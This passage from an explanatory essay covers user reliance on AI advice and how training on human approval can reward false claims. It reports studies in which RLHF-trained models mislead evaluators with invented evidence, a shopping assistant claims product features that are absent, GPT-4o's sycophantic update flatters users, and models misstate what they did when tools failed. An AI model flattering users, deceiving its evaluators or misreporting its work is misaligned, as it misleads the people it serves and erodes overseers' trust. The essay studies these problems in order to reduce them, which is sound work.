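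It would also be puzzling if the reminder worked, because the same reminder appeared under all the advice and so didn't show which advice was wrong. If the effect is real, the reminder probably made people reread the argument, which can help with a logic question because everything they need is on the page, unlike with a question about a shop's returns policy. The researchers expect that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning over time.

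The highlighting used the same kind of probabilities as the colours in the car experiment, but it worked less well. Users can look up a low-probability measurement, but a word in an argument may have a low probability just because it is an unusual choice. Participants in this study were also not supposed to look anything up.

An assistant can also express doubt in words, for example by writing that it could not confirm the returns policy, so that users know which claim to check. As with colours, this helps only if the assistant expresses doubt more often about wrong claims than about correct ones. Hedging every sentence, like ending every answer with a reminder, doesn't show users which claims are more likely to be wrong.

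All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. People took the most time when the advice left the answer unstated. In the estimation task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves spent almost twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer.

### When rejecting advice means more work

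The effort of rejecting an answer can matter as much as the effort of checking it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half only had to say whether each figure was right. The other half also had to correct any figure they said was wrong.

The people with the extra work rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the overall pattern is that people with the extra work needed more doubt before rejecting a figure.

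In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, participants who rejected an answer had to mark the faulty paragraphs and write a request. This extra work may have raised acceptance in both groups, but it doesn't explain the difference between them because both had to do it. An assistant could avoid this problem by letting users flag a doubtful claim with one click and then looking it up itself. Beck and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, with one group of reviewers finding errors and another correcting them.

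The type of error mattered far more than the design of the task. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that could be found only by understanding the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect.

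*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied a more demanding kind of involvement. Its 248 participants supervised an AI agent through six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

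People who could not edit the plans said they trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the good ones. The trust in flawed plans is less worrying because some of them still worked. The plan for paying a credit card bill, for example, led to the right result 78% of the time without any help. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time.

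Editing repaired some plans and damaged others. One flawed plan combined two currency exchanges in one step, so the agent carried out only one. The success rate for this task was zero without editing and about 12% with it. For an alarm-setting task whose plan was already correct, editing cut the success rate from about 92% to 78%.

For a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Correcting its actions raised the success rate from about one in twenty to more than one in five. Across all six errands, the success rate did not differ significantly between people who could change nothing (54%) and those who could change both the plan and the actions (56%).

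People who could edit the plan reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Those who could change both the plan and the actions took so much longer that He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30. Letting users edit plans would probably be less worthwhile with a better agent, because fewer plans would need fixing and users could damage more good ones.

### Separate labels for fit and fact

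A shopping assistant could put two labels beside each claim, "matches what you asked for" and "checked against a source". The cyclist would then see that the match with her constraints is only the assistant's claim, and that nobody has confirmed the returns policy.

The used-car experiment is a reason for caution. Its partial verdicts, like the labels, were meant to show people what the advice was based on, but people treated agreement between the verdicts as proof. The comparison is imperfect because both verdicts were about the same question, while the labels would be about different ones. Even so, a row of ticks for fit could make a recommendation look well supported when no one has checked its facts.

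The label for fit also depends on factual accuracy, because the shop meets the returns constraint only if the stated policy is real. Until the assistant has confirmed the policy, the label should read something like "30-day returns stated in the answer, not confirmed".

The label "Checked against a source" has better support, provided that it links to the relevant passage. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links were the only addition that clearly helped users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A direct link also makes checking easier, which was enough to make checking worthwhile in the earlier example of the €60 earbuds. The label must appear only when the page supports the claim, since a false "checked" is likely to stop the user from looking.

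Labeling only the exceptions may be enough. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, red marks alone worked about as well as red and green together (53% versus 58% correct), and only the combination slowed people down on the routine choices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly suggests showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict. For the cyclist, this would mean a single note that the assistant could not confirm the returns policy.

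### A prompt to check each constraint

An assistant could also list the user's constraints after its answer and put the relevant words from the answer beside each one. For example, it might show "returns of opened earbuds for at least 30 days" next to "accepts opened earbuds for 15 days" and ask whether 15 days is acceptable. The list is meant to help users notice the kind of violation that participants accepted in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

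If each comparison took ten seconds, checking three constraints would take 30 seconds, close to the 26 seconds that clarifying questions cut from people's review of the answer. To save time, the assistant could limit the prompt to the parts of the decision it had asked about, where people were most likely to accept a violation.

The results of Beck and colleagues suggest that saying "no" should be as easy as saying "yes". If "no" opens a form, people will probably confirm that an answer meets constraints it actually breaks. They may also start clicking through repeated prompts out of habit, much as doctors learn to ignore some alerts.

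The prompt would not reveal a false returns policy, because the words in the answer would match the constraint. It could make users more likely to accept such errors if confirming three constraints makes them feel they have checked everything. Researchers could test this by showing the prompt to a random subset of shoppers and giving all shoppers a mix of sound answers, answers that break a constraint and answers with a false fact. A good prompt would lead shoppers to accept fewer answers that break a constraint, without leading them to reject more sound answers or accept more answers with a false fact.

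## Training and testing assistants when approval does not track accuracy

Warnings and links help users find false claims, but training affects how many false claims an assistant makes. If the people who judge its answers during training miss the same errors that users miss, training can reward those errors.

### From ratings to behaviour

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and show it examples of good answers. A common next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works like this:

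1. People read answers to the same request and rate them, or pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model doesn't look up a shop's returns policy. It predicts what a rater would think of a sentence about the policy.

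Suppose a rater can always tell how well an answer fits the cyclist's request but catches only one in five factual errors. Two answers recommend the same earbuds. One falsely says that the shop takes back opened pairs, and the other correctly says that it doesn't. The rater awards up to five points for fit and another five if they find no error.

| | False answer that fits | True answer that fits less well |
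|---|---|---|
| Points for fit | 5 | 3 |
| Average points for accuracy | 4 (five points, four times in five) | 5 |
| Average score | 9 | 8 |

The false answer wins by a point. The true one would come out ahead only if the rater found more than 40% of errors.

Comparisons can make this worse. A rater who picks the better of the two answers chooses the false one 80% of the time. Reward models commonly turn such choices into scores *r* with the formula

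P(false answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_false − r_true)),

which here puts the false answer about 1.4 points ahead. With ratings, a rater who gave zero to any answer with a known error would bring the two averages level at 8. With comparisons, the strength of the objection is lost, and the false answer wins unless raters find at least half the errors. A majority vote doesn't help either. Five such raters working independently would choose the false answer about 94% of the time.

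A true answer that met every constraint would score 10, so this rater rewards falsehood only when the truth is disappointing.

### The early evidence

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. The feature for matching views combined the user's beliefs with their preferences, so some of what it measured was whether the answer legitimately suited what the user wanted.

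Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the endorsement usually scored lower, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Training towards such a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

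In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people checking a model's answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers trained the model that answered questions about passages with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences.

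| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after training | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |
| Mistaken judgements, before and after training | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The answers barely became more correct. In the first column, evaluators' accuracy fell below chance. Approval rose much more for wrong answers than it did overall, which suggests that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more accepting. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

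The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. But when Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came largely from the reward.

### A shopping assistant that says yes

Two later papers come closer to the cyclist's problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that could see the features of three products when the shopper could not. The researchers trained the assistant on ratings of immediate satisfaction, which another AI gave in place of real customers.

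In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then tested what one of these assistants said about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed that the feature was present in 12% of cases before the training and 68% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 21% to 85%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify the facts, but that its claims depended on them much less.

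In *RLHS*, 200 people shopped with either this kind of assistant or one trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase. They rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at first (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
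| Regret, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the second assistant. However, the assistants ran on a small model and trained on a single task, with no separate reward for accuracy. Commercial assistants train on many signals, so these figures show how the problem can arise but don't measure how often it does.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

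The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the button-based reward from that of the other changes.

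Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' approval. User feedback after the release was also among the signals that led to the withdrawal, so approval was misleading in the small trial but more useful once far more people had used the model.

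### How strong is the pull towards agreement?

Newer evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded answers in three large human preference datasets by how far they endorsed what the user had said. In two datasets, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In the third, which sampled people in five countries to capture different values, the gap was only 1.5 points. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

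Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points towards agreement in one set and 2 points against it in another. The results seem to depend heavily on who does the rating and under what instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, and training can amplify a small bias. Their results also concern agreement with users' claims, whereas a rater who misses a false returns policy that the cyclist never mentioned may have no preference for agreement.

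Some of the tendency to agree with users comes from information added after training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o mini. An assistant that stores user profiles may therefore need to leave them out when it checks a fact.

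### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings looked good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also changed its training, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

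OpenAI measured factual accuracy separately, using an AI grader that could search the web. GPT-5's standard model gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and its reasoning model gave 78% fewer than the earlier o3. The grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the human checkers did.

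Both GPT-5 models have since had successors. They differed from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the new reward. If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, the fixed test may overstate the improvement, though that would not explain the fall in real conversations as easily.

OpenAI also disabled tools such as web browsing during some training tasks and rewarded the reasoning model for admitting that it could not finish. In tests with broken browsing tools, the model misrepresented what it had done in 11% of cases, compared with 61% for o3. In the cyclist's case, if the shop's page fails to load, the assistant should say so instead of guessing "30 days".

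### Better raters and separate scores

The simplest remedy is to help raters find more errors. In the invented example, a rater with the shop's terms beside the answer might find four of every five errors. The false answer would then average 6 points and lose to the true one. But raters also need enough time to read the source. The evaluators in the reading task had the passage in front of them and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

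Experts can help where a source alone doesn't settle the matter. An assistant that gives pension advice needs their help, though a shopping assistant rarely does. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

Asking for ratings after the outcome, as in *RLHS*, also removes the reward for a pleasing falsehood if the outcome exposes it. A cyclist who likes her earbuds will never try to return them, so she will still give full marks to an answer that misstated the return policy. For advice about a pension, simulating the outcome avoids a wait of decades, but the simulation has to include the fact in question.

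Developers can also score fit and truth separately. A user can judge the fit while a program or a trained checker compares each claim with a source. This avoids relying on one person to keep the two apart, which evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues often failed to do. If training simply adds the scores, excellent fit can make up for a false claim. Giving no reward to an answer with a serious factual error prevents this, but it may also teach the assistant to say very little, so training needs to penalize unanswered questions too.

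Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy 20 sets of these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

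### Testing plans against web evidence

A program can check a constraint such as "at least 30 days" by comparing two numbers, but checking whether the 30-day figure is accurate requires a record of the facts. TREK uses an invented travel database as its record, while *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) uses one built from the web.

The researchers saved 8,210 documents about 15 cities in China and the United States, including booking pages, official notices and travellers' posts, and kept outdated and contradictory statements. An AI extracted facts such as train times and hotel names from these documents to make an answer key, and people checked every entry. The assistant being tested could search the documents but not the key. A program then compared each detail of the assistant's travel plan with the key, and scored budgets and preferences separately.

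The 228 requests came in three levels of difficulty. The table shows the simplest and most complex levels for five of the 11 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

| Model | Details correct, simple → complex | Preferences met, simple → complex | Tool calls on complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% → 69% | 64% → 50% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% → 66% | 58% → 45% | 8 |
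| o3 | 47% → 53% | 55% → 28% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 48% → 51% | 45% → 33% | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41% → 46% | 66% → 36% | 29 |

On complex requests, all 11 models got more details right but met fewer preferences than on simple ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that checking facts uses up capacity that the models need for preferences. A simpler explanation is that complex requests contained more preferences, two to eight compared with one to four. If a plan had to meet all of them, and each was equally likely to be met, doubling the number would lower a score of 64% to about 41%, even with no trade-off between accuracy and preferences.

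The researchers also link accuracy to more searching, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 came close to the best score with far fewer searches. How a model responds to a failed search may matter more, since many errors arose when models supplied the missing information from memory instead of searching again.

The scores have two limitations. The published example of the budget check passes any plan costing up to one and a half times the limit, so a $3,000 plan could count as successful for a traveller with $2,000. Also, a detail counts as correct if it matches the saved documents, which may be out of date. Saved pages work well for comparing two versions of an assistant, but an assistant answering the cyclist today has to open the shop's current terms.

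### Extra checks where users look less

An assistant can run similar checks before it shows an answer. Since every check takes time and money, it helps to know where users are least likely to catch a mistake. Zheng and colleagues propose more thorough checks on the parts of a decision that the assistant has asked about, where people accepted more violations. The assistant can identify these parts from its record of the questions it asked.

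After asking the cyclist about delivery, for example, an assistant could compare everything it says about the seller with all her constraints, including the one on returns. No one has tested whether this reduces the errors that reach users. The comparison is also better suited to catching broken constraints than false facts, which almost nobody in the small pilot found. To decide which facts to look up, an assistant should consider how likely each one is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

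### What approval is still good for

Defenders of training on approval can reply that nothing else measures fit as well. No database records whether the cyclist likes green earbuds or finds an answer too long. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 AI responses and found that asking people for their general priorities is a poor substitute. Participants had given factuality an average importance of 89 out of 100, about the same as helpfulness. Yet features not in the survey, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly linked to their ratings as simple text measures of the qualities they had said they wanted. Specific comments were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

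Approval is a useful measure of whether a recommendation suits a user's taste, so a team that ignored it would build a worse assistant. But when a user's requirement concerns the outside world, the user can judge only the description they are given. Shoppers in the *RLHS* experiment were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought.

A product team should therefore keep its satisfaction scores and measure several other things beside them:

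- **Supported claims.** In a sample of real answers, what share of the factual claims does a current source support? The team should count claims that nobody could verify separately from false ones.
- **Broken constraints.** How often does a recommendation miss a stated requirement, with no allowance for near misses?
- **Satisfaction by accuracy.** How do ratings of accurate answers compare with ratings of inaccurate ones? If users give them 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5, a rise in satisfaction says almost nothing about accuracy.
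- **Acceptance of right and wrong advice.** In tests with consenting users, how often do people accept sound answers, and how often do they accept answers with planted errors?
- **Later outcomes.** How many people return the product, cancel the booking or change their rating after a few weeks?

The team should set minimum standards for supported claims and constraints before it sees the satisfaction results. If it averages everything into one score, an assistant's likeability can make up for lower accuracy, and the team will be tempted to release the assistant for the same reason OpenAI released its update.
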